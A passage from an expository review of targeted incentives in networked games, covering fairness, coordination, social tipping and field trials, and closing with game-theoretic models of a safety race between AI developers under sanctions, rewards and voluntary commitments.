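The cheapest policies under the population-wide and neighbourhood rules use payments of about 56 or 75, while a player with two connections earns at most 1.5 from the game. The size of these payments makes sense given what the richest unfair players earn. By Barabási and Albert's growth formula, the largest hub in a network of 2,000 has around 90 connections. An LL player at that hub would earn about 45 if all its neighbours were also LL, and 67 if they were all HL. A payment of 56.23 lifts even the poorest fair player above 45, and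 one of 74.98 lifts it above 67. Fair players then win nearly every comparison, wherever they are in the network.

Cimpeanu and colleagues found that such payments pushed the population to one extreme. Once nearly everybody was fair, unfair players struggled to recover, and the institution had nothing left to pay for. The worst results came from mid-sized payments combined with a high threshold. These payments were large enough to move the population towards fairness but too small to do it fast, so many players qualified round after round, including many whose payment made no difference. Under the neighbourhood rule on BA networks, a payment of 17.78 instead of 56.23 would save money only if it needed fewer than about 3.2 payments per player to have the same effect.

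An institution can also try to save by waiting until fair players are rare. The cheapest population-wide policy for 75 per cent on BA networks supports HH players only when they make up at most a fifth of the population, although a quarter start out as HH. Waiting means fewer recipients, but it also lets unfair players establish themselves, which raises the payment needed to dislodge them. The policy is also hard to budget for. Its standard error over 20 runs implies that the cost of a single run typically differed from the average by about 65,000, or almost 40 per cent, compared with about 4,000 for the neighbourhood policy on BA networks.

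Large payments are difficult because the institution needs the money at the beginning. In the neighbourhood policy on BA networks, about 1,000 players start as fair responders, and roughly four in five of them have few enough fair responders around them to qualify. The first round would cost about 45,000, or two fifths of the total. The hub policy costs at most 178 in its first round. Its average first-round cost is about 44, because it pays only HH players and a quarter of players start as HH. A charity with a steady income but no reserves might well prefer to pay the hubs, even if it ends up paying more in total.

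### Looser eligibility on unequal networks

The neighbourhood policies in the table pay fair responders on both BA and DMS networks, including LH players, who reject low offers but also make them. Targeting this loosely was usually a mistake on the lattice. Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of strategies that can coexist on a network with unequal connections. Frequent random switching produced similar variety on the lattice and made looser targets worthwhile there too.

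Judging by the payoffs, LH players could be useful in such a mixture as a stage on the way from unfair to fair. An LH player earns at most 0.05 less per game than an LL player, so almost any payment puts it ahead of an LL player with the same number of connections. LL players in turn earn almost nothing against LH. Once HH players are nearby, they do better than LH players, earning 0.50 instead of 0.30 against HH and 0.20 instead of 0 against LH. Without HH players nearby, LH does not lead to fairness, since two LH players reject each other's offers and both earn nothing. This may be why LH was less helpful on the lattice, where neighbours are likely to become alike.

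With the looser target, the institution has less to find out, because it only has to observe how people react to bad offers and can ignore what they offer themselves. Cimpeanu and colleagues advise institutions to be strict about hubs and lenient about players with few connections, which is practical in that there are only a few hubs to investigate. Their results on BA networks support this advice, since five of the six cheapest hub policies pay only HH. On DMS networks, which are more realistic, five of the six use a looser target, so the advice doesn't apply there.

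Cost also depends on which half of fairness the institution relaxes. None of the cheapest policies on BA networks pays all fair proposers, and Cimpeanu and colleagues found that target much more expensive on average than the other two. It appears among the cheapest policies only on DMS networks, under the population-wide rule and some of the hub rules. (At one point they write instead that fair responders become a viable target only in clustered networks, but their cost figures for BA networks contradict this.) Rewarding people for rejecting unfair offers therefore seems a better default than rewarding them for making fair ones.

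### Fair-minded people at the hubs of a laboratory network

In all these simulations fairness spreads because players copy whoever earns more. People may have other reasons to raise their offers. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, report an experiment in which nobody was paid extra for fairness and the researchers chose only who sat where. (The first author is Xiao Han, not The Anh Han.)

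Each group had 24 proposers and 24 responders, who kept their roles throughout. For the first 30 rounds, participants played with four random partners per round, and the researchers identified the six responders who had insisted on the highest offers. They then put everyone on a fixed network in which each proposer had four responders as neighbours. In one version, all responders also had four neighbours. In the other two, six responders had seven neighbours and the other eighteen had three. The researchers put the six demanding responders in the central positions in one of these two versions and in peripheral positions in the other.

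Offers were highest, averaging 47.9 out of 100, when the six demanding responders were in the centre of the network. More than 90 per cent of proposers made offers close to the one that would have earned them most against their neighbours' latest demands. They were responding to the threat of rejection, so even selfish proposers made generous offers when they were next to a demanding responder. Other responders who shared a proposer with one of the six then raised their own demands.

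The position of demanding responders in a network can determine which offer earns a proposer more. Suppose demanding responders accept only 40, others accept 20, and a share w of a proposer's connections lead to demanding responders. Offering 40 always earns the proposer 60, while offering 20 earns 80 from the others and nothing from demanding responders, an average of 80 × (1 − w). The higher offer is therefore better when w is above one quarter. Six demanding responders account for 7/16 of all connections in the centre, which makes 40 the better offer, but only 3/16 at the periphery, which makes 20 better. On the regular network they account for exactly one quarter, so the two offers earn the same.

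Putting demanding responders at the hubs sometimes raises offers only slightly compared with placing them at random. Han, Ma and colleagues simulated scale-free networks of 1,000 players, with responders' demands drawn from data on 88,595 people. With about four connections per responder, the average offer was 43.5 when the most demanding responders had the most connections, 40.9 when placement was random, and 34.0 when the most demanding had the fewest. Compared with random placement, giving demanding responders the most connections thus raised the average offer by less than 3 points, while giving them the fewest lowered it by about 7.

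The demanding responders also earned more than the others once the network was fixed, although they had sacrificed money when partners changed every round. So where relationships last, an institution may not need to compensate such people for long, if at all. It would still have to find them, which took 30 rounds of observation here, and be able to move them or connect them to others. The experiment doesn't show whether a hub's influence reaches the periphery of a very unequal network, because the best-connected participants had only seven neighbours and the least connected had three.

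## Targeting people who weigh incentives and norms for themselves

Most proposers in the laboratory experiment on fairness chose the offer that would earn them the most, which game theorists call a best response. The simulations of cooperation and fairness instead assume that players imitate high-earning neighbours, so a rich hub gains followers. A best responder doesn't care how much a neighbouring hub earns. The hub can influence this player only if the hub's behaviour changes which choice earns the player the most.

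### Best responders in the prisoner's dilemma

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.8, a player earns 0.8 less per cooperating neighbour by cooperating than by defecting, and an institution has to pay more than that difference to make cooperation worthwhile. It must pay a hub with 50 cooperating neighbours more than 40 in every round. To sustain full cooperation among best responders in the opening seven-player network, it would have to pay more than 11.2 in every round, whereas the neighbourhood rule achieved full cooperation among imitators for 12 in total.

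Paying a hub to cooperate also adds 0.8 to the payment that each of its neighbours needs, because a cooperating hub is one more player to exploit. In the public goods game, a hub doesn't affect its neighbours' choices, so the institution has to pay for each contribution separately. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) points out that a best responder's decision to contribute doesn't depend on what others do, because the player's own contribution brings the same return either way.

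Targeting is more useful in coordination games, where people want to match their neighbours, as when they choose a messaging app or follow a local custom. If the institution gets one person to switch, switching becomes more attractive to that person's neighbours, and some may switch without being paid.

### Whom to pay next

In *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks* (2018), James Riehl, Pouria Ramazi and Ming Cao developed a method for choosing whom to pay in such games. They distinguish a uniform reward, which the institution offers to everyone who chooses the desired option, from targeted rewards, which can differ from person to person.

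In a star network of four players, Mia has three neighbours, Jon, Kai and Sue, who are connected only to her. All four use an old app, and each earns 1 for every neighbour who uses the same app. Players reconsider one at a time, and each switches to the new app if the payment for switching exceeds the number of neighbours on the old app minus the number on the new one. At the start, Mia needs slightly more than 3 to switch, and the others each need slightly more than 1.

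If the institution offers everyone the same reward per connection, nobody switches until the reward exceeds 1. With six connections (three for Mia and one for each of the others), the total is just over 6 per round. If the institution pays only Mia, the total is just over 3, and the others follow her without being paid. The cheapest solution is to pay two of the outer players just over 1 each. Mia then has two neighbours on the new app and one on the old, so she switches, and the last player follows. Once everybody has switched, nobody wants to go back and the payments can stop.

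In a large network, the institution can't try every combination. *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2021) studies the closely related problem of finding the smallest set of players who, if forced to switch, would lead everyone else to switch. It proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

Riehl, Ramazi and Cao therefore build the solution one player at a time. For each candidate, they calculate the smallest reward that would make a difference and simulate what the other players would then do. They divide the resulting progress by the reward, pay the candidate with the highest ratio, and repeat the procedure from the new state until everyone has switched or the budget is exhausted. Sakhaei and colleagues propose a simpler version that measures progress by the number of players who switch:

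score = number of players who switch / reward^β

Here β sets how strongly a high price counts against a candidate. In the star, with β = 1, Mia scores 4/3 and each outer player scores 1, so the institution pays Mia and spends 3, which is 1 more than necessary. With β = 4, the value Sakhaei and colleagues use for the original method in their simulations, Mia scores only 4/81, so the institution pays Jon first. Mia then needs just over 1 instead of 3, and the total is 2. A method that looks one step ahead can therefore overpay for a central player who would have been much cheaper after another player was paid.

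### Why payments cannot backfire in these games

The method depends on predicting what happens after a payment. *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2017) proves that, in a broad class of coordination games, if the players have stopped changing their choices before the institution offers rewards, no one abandons the desired option afterwards. It also proves that the players reach the same final state regardless of the order in which they reconsider, so one simulation per candidate is enough.

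These results apply to imitators as well as best responders, provided that every player earns more from a neighbour who makes the same choice. The prisoner's dilemma violates this condition, because a defector earns more from a cooperator than from another defector. The payment to Ivo did harm in the sixteen-player network because Lena's return to cooperation raised Hugo's earnings, which it would have lowered in a coordination game. The harmful cycles on BA networks are therefore a danger of the prisoner's dilemma combined with imitation, and an institution that promotes a common standard has less reason to worry about them.

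Best responders are easier for an institution to influence when nobody has adopted the behavior it wants to promote. If everyone uses the old app, a payment can make a best responder switch, but no reward can make imitators switch because they have nobody on the new app to copy.

The guarantee fails if some people prefer to differ from their neighbours. *Control of networked coordination games* (Cao, 2023) gives the example of two players, one who wants to match the other and one who wants to differ. They never settle down, because whenever one is satisfied, the other wants to switch.

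### What the ranking saves

The 2017 study measured costs in simulations of imitators in coordination games. Riehl and colleagues scattered players at random over a square and connected those who were close to each other. They then compared several ways of choosing whom to reward next:

| Whom the institution rewards next | Average reward, networks of different sizes | Average reward, 20 players, different densities of connections | Average reward, 20 players, different variation in payoffs |
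|---|---|---|---|
| A random player | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| The player with the most neighbours | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| The player who needs the smallest reward | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| The player with the largest effect | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.131 |
| The player with the largest effect per unit of reward | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Cheapest solution, found by exhaustive search | – | 0.063 | 0.116 |

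Choosing players by their effect per unit of reward costs between 18 and 49 per cent less than choosing them at random, and at most 2 per cent more than the cheapest solution where that is known. Paying the player with the most neighbours costs at most about 3 per cent more than using the full ranking, so an institution that knows only how many connections people have would lose little in these networks. These networks have no very large hubs, though, so the results may not hold for scale-free networks.

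Targeted rewards were also much cheaper than uniform ones. Riehl and colleagues found that this advantage grew with network size among best responders but shrank among imitators. A uniform reward has to be large enough for the most reluctant player who won't follow others without a reward, and a bigger network is more likely to contain somebody very reluctant. That could explain the result for best responders, but not the opposite result for imitators.

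### When efforts reinforce each other and when they replace each other

Many decisions are about how much to do. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study a planner who can raise or lower people's incentives to make an effort. Each person's best response is

effort = own incentive + β × (sum of neighbours' efforts).

In this equation β measures how people react to each other. If β is positive, efforts reinforce each other, as when students work harder because their friends do. If β is negative, people do less when their neighbours do more, as firms might when they compete for the same customers. The planner wants to maximise the players' total welfare. Changing one person's incentive costs the square of the change, and the total cost cannot exceed a budget C.

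Suppose all four players in the star start with an incentive of 1. If β = 0.2 and the planner raises Mia's incentive by 1, her effort rises by 1.14 and each neighbour's by 0.23, so total effort rises by 1.82. The same change for Jon raises total effort by 1.36, so Mia is the better target. If β = −0.2, Mia's effort again rises by 1.14, but each neighbour's falls by 0.23. Total effort rises by only 0.45, compared with 0.91 if the planner chooses Jon.

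Galeotti and colleagues solve the general problem with the network's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of incentive changes to which efforts respond in exactly the same pattern, only larger or smaller. The factor is 1/(1 − βλ), where λ is the eigenvalue that belongs to the pattern. Two patterns matter in the star:

- Mia's incentive changes by 0.71 and each outer player's by 0.41 in the same direction. Here λ = 1.73, and these numbers are the players' eigenvector centralities, the measure used to rank hubs in the fairness simulations.
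- Mia's incentive changes by 0.71 and each outer player's by 0.41 in the opposite direction, with λ = −1.73.

At β = 0.2, the network multiplies changes in the same direction by 1.53 and changes in opposite directions by only 0.74. At β = −0.2, the two factors are swapped. The planner should therefore push everyone in the same direction, and central players hardest, when efforts reinforce each other. When efforts replace each other, the planner should push neighbours in opposite directions, so that a rise in one person's effort and a fall in a neighbour's amplify each other.

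The best policy also depends on the incentives people already have. For a budget of C = 0.1, and with welfare equal to half the sum of squared efforts, as in Galeotti and colleagues' investment game, the formulas give the following gains for the star:

| How the planner spends 0.1 | Welfare gain, β = 0.2 | Welfare gain, β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia only | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Jon only | 0.68 | 0.35 |
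| Jon, Kai and Sue equally | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| The best policy | 1.55 | 0.60 |

When efforts reinforce each other, the best policy raises Mia's incentive by 0.21 and the other players' by 0.14 each. When efforts replace each other, it lowers Mia's by 0.07 and raises the others' by 0.18 each. In this second case, spending the whole budget on Mia, the best-connected player, would waste nearly all of it.

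The best policy includes everybody because costs rise with the square of the change, so a large change for one person is more expensive than small changes for several. Galeotti and colleagues show that if costs rise in proportion to the change, the planner should target a single person. In the star, this would be Mia when efforts reinforce each other and one of the outer players when they don't. Squared costs are reasonable if each position in the network stands for a group of people. The planner can then start with people who are almost willing to act and need little money, and has to pay more for each additional person.

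When the budget is large, the starting incentives no longer matter, and changing incentives in proportion to the relevant eigenvector is close to optimal. How large the budget must be depends on the network. If efforts reinforce each other but the network consists of two communities with few links between them, a planner needs a much larger budget before this simple rule works well. In the star with β = 0.2, the rule achieves 99.8 per cent of the best possible gain with a budget of only C = 0.1.

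### One-off payments and backsliding

People who adopt a new behaviour for money may give it up when the money stops. *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations* (Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues, 2025) studies an institution that pays some people once, at the start, in the hope that the rest will follow. Researchers call such a self-sustaining change social tipping.

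People in this model choose between an old and a new product. They want to match their neighbours but also have preferences of their own. Someone with k neighbours, all of whom use the old product, switches for a payment just above

ω × k − preference for the new product,

where ω is the value of matching one neighbour. In most of the simulations, 1,000 people were connected in a BA network with at least ten neighbours each, and ω was 0.5. With a mild preference of 1 for the new product, a person with ten neighbours costs 4 and a hub with 100 neighbours costs 49. Hubs are expensive because they have the most neighbours to fall out of step with.

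For the same reason, hubs are likely to switch back. The person with ten neighbours stays with the new product if more than four of them use it, while the hub needs more than 49 of its 100. Suppose that, in the star, the institution pays once, nobody prefers either app, and one randomly chosen player reconsiders at a time.

| Who receives a one-off payment | Cost (just over) | Chance that everyone switches |
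|---|---|---|
| Two outer players | 2 | 1/3 |
| Mia | 3 | 1/2 |
| Three outer players | 3 | 1/2 |
| Mia and one outer player | 4 | 2/3 |
| Mia and two outer players | 5 | certain |

If the institution pays only Mia, success depends on whether two of her neighbours reconsider before she does. If it pays only the outer players, they may return to the old app before Mia moves. Paying two outer players always works if the institution keeps paying them until Mia has switched, as in Riehl, Ramazi and Cao's model, but an institution that can pay only once needs to pay a larger group.

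Mittal and colleagues looked for the cheapest group that would bring 90 per cent of people to the new product in at least three quarters of the simulated populations. They chose people by number of connections, by clustering, by preference, or at random. If the institution knew only the network, hubs were the cheapest choice when people strongly preferred the old product, and people with few connections were cheapest when they strongly preferred the new one. For preferences between these extremes, the cheapest choice was people whose neighbours know each other, a group that contains both hubs and less connected people.

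If the institution also knew people's preferences, it usually did best to pay those who liked the new product most, because they need the smallest payments and are least likely to switch back. Earlier research had recommended starting with the most resistant people, since the others would then follow more easily, but it assumed that everyone costs the same to convert. Results were similar on 74 real friendship networks among American adolescents.

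Targeting hubs was the cheapest choice under a wider range of conditions when people could not abandon a behaviour after adopting it. The advice may therefore differ between solar panels, which few people take down, and eating less meat, which people can give up the next day. Targeting hubs also worked better when each neighbour had less influence on people with many neighbours. A hub then costs no more to incentivise than anybody else but still influences as many people. The imitation models involved a similar choice between absolute and degree-normalised payoffs, but normalisation there reduced hubs' influence, whereas here it reduces the cost of incentivising them.

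In a population divided into two camps, paying the enthusiasts may convert only their own camp. Mittal and colleagues found that paying resistant people was then cheaper, provided the population favoured the new product on average, though the change took much longer. If the population was strongly opposed, choosing people by their preferences did worse than choosing them at random, and paying hubs worked well because they exist in both camps.

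The cheapest policy may not be the fairest or the fastest. Paying hubs gives large sums to a few people, while paying people with few connections spreads the money most evenly but requires the most recipients. Paying more people than necessary speeds up the change, but beyond a certain point each extra payment adds cost but saves little time.

### Choosing well-connected people in real villages

Field trials can test whether well-connected people pass a behaviour on. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* is the protocol for a trial in rural Honduras of a programme that promotes healthy behaviour around pregnancy, birth and early childhood. The researchers planned to assign 176 villages at random to sixteen versions of the programme. The versions differ in the share of people who receive it, which has eight levels, and in whether those people are chosen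 at random or by their position in the village's social network.

This design can separate the effect of reaching more people from the effect of reaching better-connected ones. If a village where the programme reaches a few well-connected people does as well as one where it reaches many randomly chosen people, the difference is how many fewer people the programme needs to reach when it targets. An institution could use this figure directly, since a visit to a well-connected household presumably costs about as much as any other.

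But the programme spreads information and norms rather than paying people to cooperate. A mother who learns how to protect her baby's health benefits from using that knowledge even if no one else in the village does. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator gives something up, and a neighbour who sees this may exploit it. Success in such a trial would therefore support the models in which people want to match each other more than it would support those in which they are tempted to free-ride.

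Experiments with real money suggest that the difference matters. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* reports that generous contributions did not spread from person to person when people played a public goods game with the same network neighbours in every round. Fowler and Christakis had concluded in 2010 that cooperation spreads through up to three degrees of separation. Their data came from a game in which the experimenters put people into new groups after every round, so distance in their analysis partly measures how a person's present behaviour depends on their own past behaviour. The web-based experiment is closer to the case of an institution paying a hub in a fixed network, and its result gives little reason to expect that the hub's neighbours would contribute more without being paid themselves.

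### Changing behaviour to get the money

People who weigh incentives for themselves will also notice how the institution decides whom to pay, and they could exploit it. On the lattice, under the one-defector rule with a payment of 5.5, a lone defector earns 7.2 and its four neighbours earn 8.5 each. If the defector starts to cooperate, the payments stop and all five earn 4. A defector that simply imitates its richer neighbours will do this unintentionally, but five people who understand the rule would keep the one defector defecting, at a cost to the institution of 22 per round.

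The influence rule is harder to exploit in this way, because a hub receives the money whatever its neighbours do. People could instead try to become hubs, which is easy where the institution counts friends on a social network and harder where each connection is a working relationship.

Mittal and colleagues point out that personalised payments may lead people to exaggerate their resistance to change in order to receive more. They suggest a flat payment instead, with the amount depending on the group the institution wants to reach. However, flat payments can cost more. If three people would switch for payments of 1, 2 and 6, personalised payments total 9 if everyone is honest, while a flat payment that persuades all three totals 18. In this example, the institution should personalise unless it expects people to more than double their demands.

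How far people can exaggerate their price depends on whether the institution has an alternative. In the star, the institution needs only two of the three outer players, so if Jon demands 2, it can turn to Sue. A hub that provides the only link between two parts of a network has no competitor and can ask for nearly the full cost of converting the other part directly. Simulations in which players reveal their true price leave out this further disadvantage of relying on hubs.

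People can respond to fines by cooperating only when they expect to be inspected. Suppose an institution can inspect 10 of 100 people, defection gains a person 1, and the fine is 20. If the institution picks the ten at random and in secret, everyone faces an expected fine of 2, so all 100 best responders cooperate and nobody pays a fine. If people know that it always inspects the ten best-connected, those ten cooperate and the other 90 defect. The ten cooperating hubs might have won over some of the others if people were imitators. An institution that punishes best responders should keep its targets secret but make sure everybody knows about the punishment. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) examines the role of such signalled threats in the evolution of cooperation.

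## The AI race game and incentives applied to all developers

Companies that compete to develop a technology can also face a dilemma, because safety work lowers the risk of a disaster but takes time, and a company that skips it may finish first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race for leadership in a field of AI as a game between safe and unsafe teams. Later studies added sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments. These models assume a well-mixed population, so the incentives apply to all teams alike. Cimpeanu and colleagues have since modelled the race on networks with hubs.

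### The rules of the race

Two teams race to complete W development steps. A safe team takes one step per round and pays a safety cost c. An unsafe team does not pay this cost and takes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

During the race, the market for early products is worth b per round, and the teams share it in proportion to their speed. In each round, an unsafe team has a probability q of being exposed. If exposed, it sells nothing in that round, and a rival that is not exposed gets the whole market. An unsafe team may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The probability of a disaster rises with the share of rounds in which the team was unsafe, up to p for a team that never takes precautions.

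Suppose that s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, W = 100 and B = 10,000, so the prize is worth 100 per round. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the average payoffs per round are as follows:

| Team | Rival | Product earnings | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c = 1 | B/(2W) = 50 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c = 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) = 1.2 | sB/W = 150 | (1 − p) × 151.2 = 75.6 |
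| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − q²)b/2 = 1.5 | sB/(2W) = 75 | (1 − p) × 76.5 = 38.3 |

The prize is worth more per round to an unsafe winner because it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100.

Two safe teams earn 51 each, while two unsafe teams earn only 38.3 each, so all teams would be better off if all were safe. But an unsafe team earns more than a safe one would, whatever its rival does. Teams copy each other by the Fermi rule, so unsafe development spreads.

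More inspections would barely help. An unsafe team caught in every round would still earn 75 against a safe rival, because it loses its sales but keeps the prize. Retaliation doesn't help either. A team that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, because both move at the same speed from then on.

### Three zones of risk

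Han and colleagues call a race early when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, as it is here. Everything except the prize then hardly matters. Two safe teams each earn about B/(2W) and two unsafe teams about (1 − p) × sB/(2W), so safety is better for the teams as a group when

p > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which behaviour spreads, one can compare a safe and an unsafe team when half of their rivals are safe and half are unsafe. The safe team wins half the prize against safe rivals and nothing against unsafe ones. The unsafe team wins the whole prize from safe rivals and half of it against unsafe ones, faster in both cases but subject to the risk of disaster. Safety does better when

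p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the two conditions divide early races into three zones:

| Zone | Risk of disaster | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | safe | unsafe |
| Compliance | above 0.78 | safe | safe |

A regulator has a reason to step in only in the dilemma zone, which is less uniform than the table suggests. Up to a risk of about 0.67, a team does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above that, a team does best to be safe if its rival is safe, so the race becomes a coordination game. At a risk of 0.7, for example, safety spreads without intervention once about 79 per cent of teams are safe.

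The dilemma zone grows when there are more than two teams per race. For five teams it extends to a risk of 0.94, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others.

### A long race can be too safe

The prize matters less the further away it is. If W is 1,000,000 and everything else stays the same, the game is in the late regime, where the prize is worth 0.01 per round and the teams earn mainly from their products.

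Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.1. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 1.35 each. But a safe team with an unsafe rival earns 1.8, since it often has the market to itself. Safe and unsafe teams earn the same, about 1.12, when about 85 per cent of teams are safe. They would each earn more, 1.35, if all were unsafe. A regulator who wants to maximise the teams' earnings should therefore encourage unsafe development or monitor it less. Without any monitoring, every team would be unsafe and earn 1.8.

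Teams that copy their rival's last move make development in a long race even more cautious, because a small head start no longer decides the race and the threat to retaliate is effective. Without monitoring, this strategy can spread at any risk above 0.25, although unsafe development earns the teams more at risks up to 0.5.

In this model, exposing an unsafe product only costs its developer money. If exposure also protects customers from harm, the advice to monitor less may be wrong even where following it raises the teams' earnings. Han and colleagues tested disasters that also hit the rival team, but did not include harm to people outside the race. Harm to the rival made no difference to the zones in early races, since a safe team that has lost the race has only its 1.8 per round left to lose.

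### What it would cost to pay every safe team

In the early race with a risk of 0.5, a population-wide payment has to be large. When nearly all teams are unsafe, a safe team earns 1.8 and an unsafe one 38.3, so the institution must pay each safe team more than 36.5 per round for safety to spread. When nearly all teams are safe, a team that turns unsafe earns 75.6 instead of 51, so the payment can fall to just under 25 per round but can never stop. Paying two safe teams this lower amount for 100 rounds takes about 4,900, almost half the prize. At a risk of 0.7, the institution would have to pay each safe team a little over 21 per round at first and could stop once 79 per cent of teams were safe.

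Encouraging safety by reducing the prize is difficult. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely. Sharing takes the same proportion from safe and unsafe winners, so it barely changes their relative positions. In the example, the prize would have to shrink by about 98 per cent before safety spread. The review also notes that several AI systems might succeed side by side, in which case there may be no single prize to win and the early regime would not describe the situation correctly.

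### Sanctions and rewards among competitors

Since speed decides an early race, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies incentives that change speed directly. Competitors apply these incentives, not an institution. A safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, or speed up a safe rival by lending staff or expertise. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

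Sanctions can work even when they hurt both sides equally. Suppose a safe team gives up its entire speed of 1 to slow its unsafe rival from 1.5 to 0.5. The rival still wins, but after 198 rounds instead of 67, and at a risk of 0.5 its average payoff falls from about 76 to 27. Sanctioning teams earn nothing in such races, but they earn 51 when they meet each other. In general they gain the upper hand over unsafe teams when

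p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where r is the number of rounds the slowed race takes. Here the threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. If the sanction stops both teams completely, it falls to 0.33 and covers the whole dilemma zone. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, punishment among players promotes cooperation only when it hurts the punished player much more than the punisher.

The gains may not last. When no unsafe teams are left, safe teams that never sanction anyone do as well as those that do, and can replace the sanctioning teams by chance. Unsafe teams can then return.

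Rewards have a more serious free-rider problem, because a safe team that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that gives it. Teams that reward others remain rare, but they still help safety by doing well against unsafe teams, provided the reward adds more speed than the giver loses. If a team gives up 1.5 in speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, the threshold falls to 0.44. Han and colleagues found sanctions at least as effective as rewards in most of the dilemma zone, except where rewards were both large and very efficient.

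### When sanctions suppress worthwhile risks

Efficient sanctions can also stop development that is worth its risk, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose the risk of disaster is only 0.1, which puts the race in the innovation zone, and a safe team can slow an unsafe rival to 0.5 by reducing its own speed by only 0.1. The safe team now wins the race and earns about 92 per round, while the unsafe team earns 1.4. Sanctioning teams take over and then earn 51 each, about a quarter less than the 69 they would have earned if everybody had been unsafe.

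Rewards did not cause this problem. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk of a new technology is unknown, and strong sanctions when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. But rewards were harmless partly because free riders kept displacing the teams that gave them. Free riders wouldn't displace an institution with its own budget, and if it paid safe teams more than about 85 per round, it too would stop unsafe development at a risk of 0.1.

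A fixed fine could avoid over-regulation even if nobody knows the risk. The right amount is half the prize per round, B/(2W). In the example, this is 50 per round, which makes safety the better choice against any rival throughout the dilemma zone and leaves unsafe development more profitable at risks clearly below 0.33. Paying every safe team 50 per round would have the same effect on behaviour, but two safe teams would together receive as much from the institution as the prize is worth. The fine costs the institution almost nothing once everyone is safe. However, the institution would have to know the size of the prize and be able to collect from teams that have just suffered a disaster. Sanctions on speed are more likely to over-regulate because they can take away the whole prize, however small the risk.

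Whether a sanction goes too far also depends on the harm to outsiders. When the probability of disaster is 0.1, two unsafe teams together earn about 2,400 more than two safe ones over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race. Stopping unsafe development would still be better overall if a disaster did more than 24,000 of harm to people outside the race, which is 2.4 times the prize. A serious accident with advanced AI could plausibly do that much harm, so the innovation zone may be much smaller when outsiders are counted.

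### Commitments that teams are free to refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a way to reduce unsafe development without first estimating its risk. Before each race, the two teams can commit themselves to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A team that refuses may be unsafe without any penalty. A team that commits and then breaks its word faces a sanction. There are five kinds of team:

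| Team | Offers to commit | If both commit | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | yes | safe | unsafe |
| Committed, punishes cheats | yes | safe, and slows down a rival that cheats | unsafe |
| Cheat | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| Independent and safe | no | – | safe |
| Independent and unsafe | no | – | unsafe |

Committed teams develop unsafely against any team that refuses to commit, so an independent unsafe team cannot exploit their caution. At a risk of 0.5, an unsafe team earns about 38 against them, while two committed teams earn 51 each, less the small cost of making the commitment, so commitment spreads. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe teams earn 69 each, so refusing to commit is more profitable and unsafe development spreads. A team deciding whether to commit is in effect choosing between both teams being safe and both being unsafe, which is the same comparison that determines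 what is best for the teams as a group.

Sanctions are still necessary against cheats, who would otherwise beat teams that kept their commitments and win the whole prize. When a sanction slowed the punishing team as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution, rather than the committed teams, imposed the sanctions. Having the institution slow every unsafe team caused over-regulation, but having it slow only those that had broken a commitment reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone without affecting the innovation zone.

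Punishing only teams that break a safety commitment is a kind of targeting, based on what a team has promised rather than its position in a network. Han and colleagues leave the cheapest way to enforce commitments to later research, so the study doesn't estimate how much an institution would save. The institution should have fewer teams to punish, but it must still check whether committed teams are acting safely.

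The model also assumes that teams copy each other based on average payoffs, which already include the risk of disaster. Real teams would see an unsafe rival's profits long before any disaster, and might conclude that refusing to commit is profitable when it isn't. With commitments, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk, but someone still needs a roughly accurate estimate.

*Both eyes open* (2023) addresses the problem of finding unsafe teams by modelling a market in which a government pays private regulators to inspect AI companies. Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour made the market unstable, perhaps because successful deterrence leaves them nothing to catch. Paying them unless they miss unsafe behaviour worked better. The study also warns against very generous payments, which can lead to over-regulation, unless the harm to outsiders is large.

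### How people played the race

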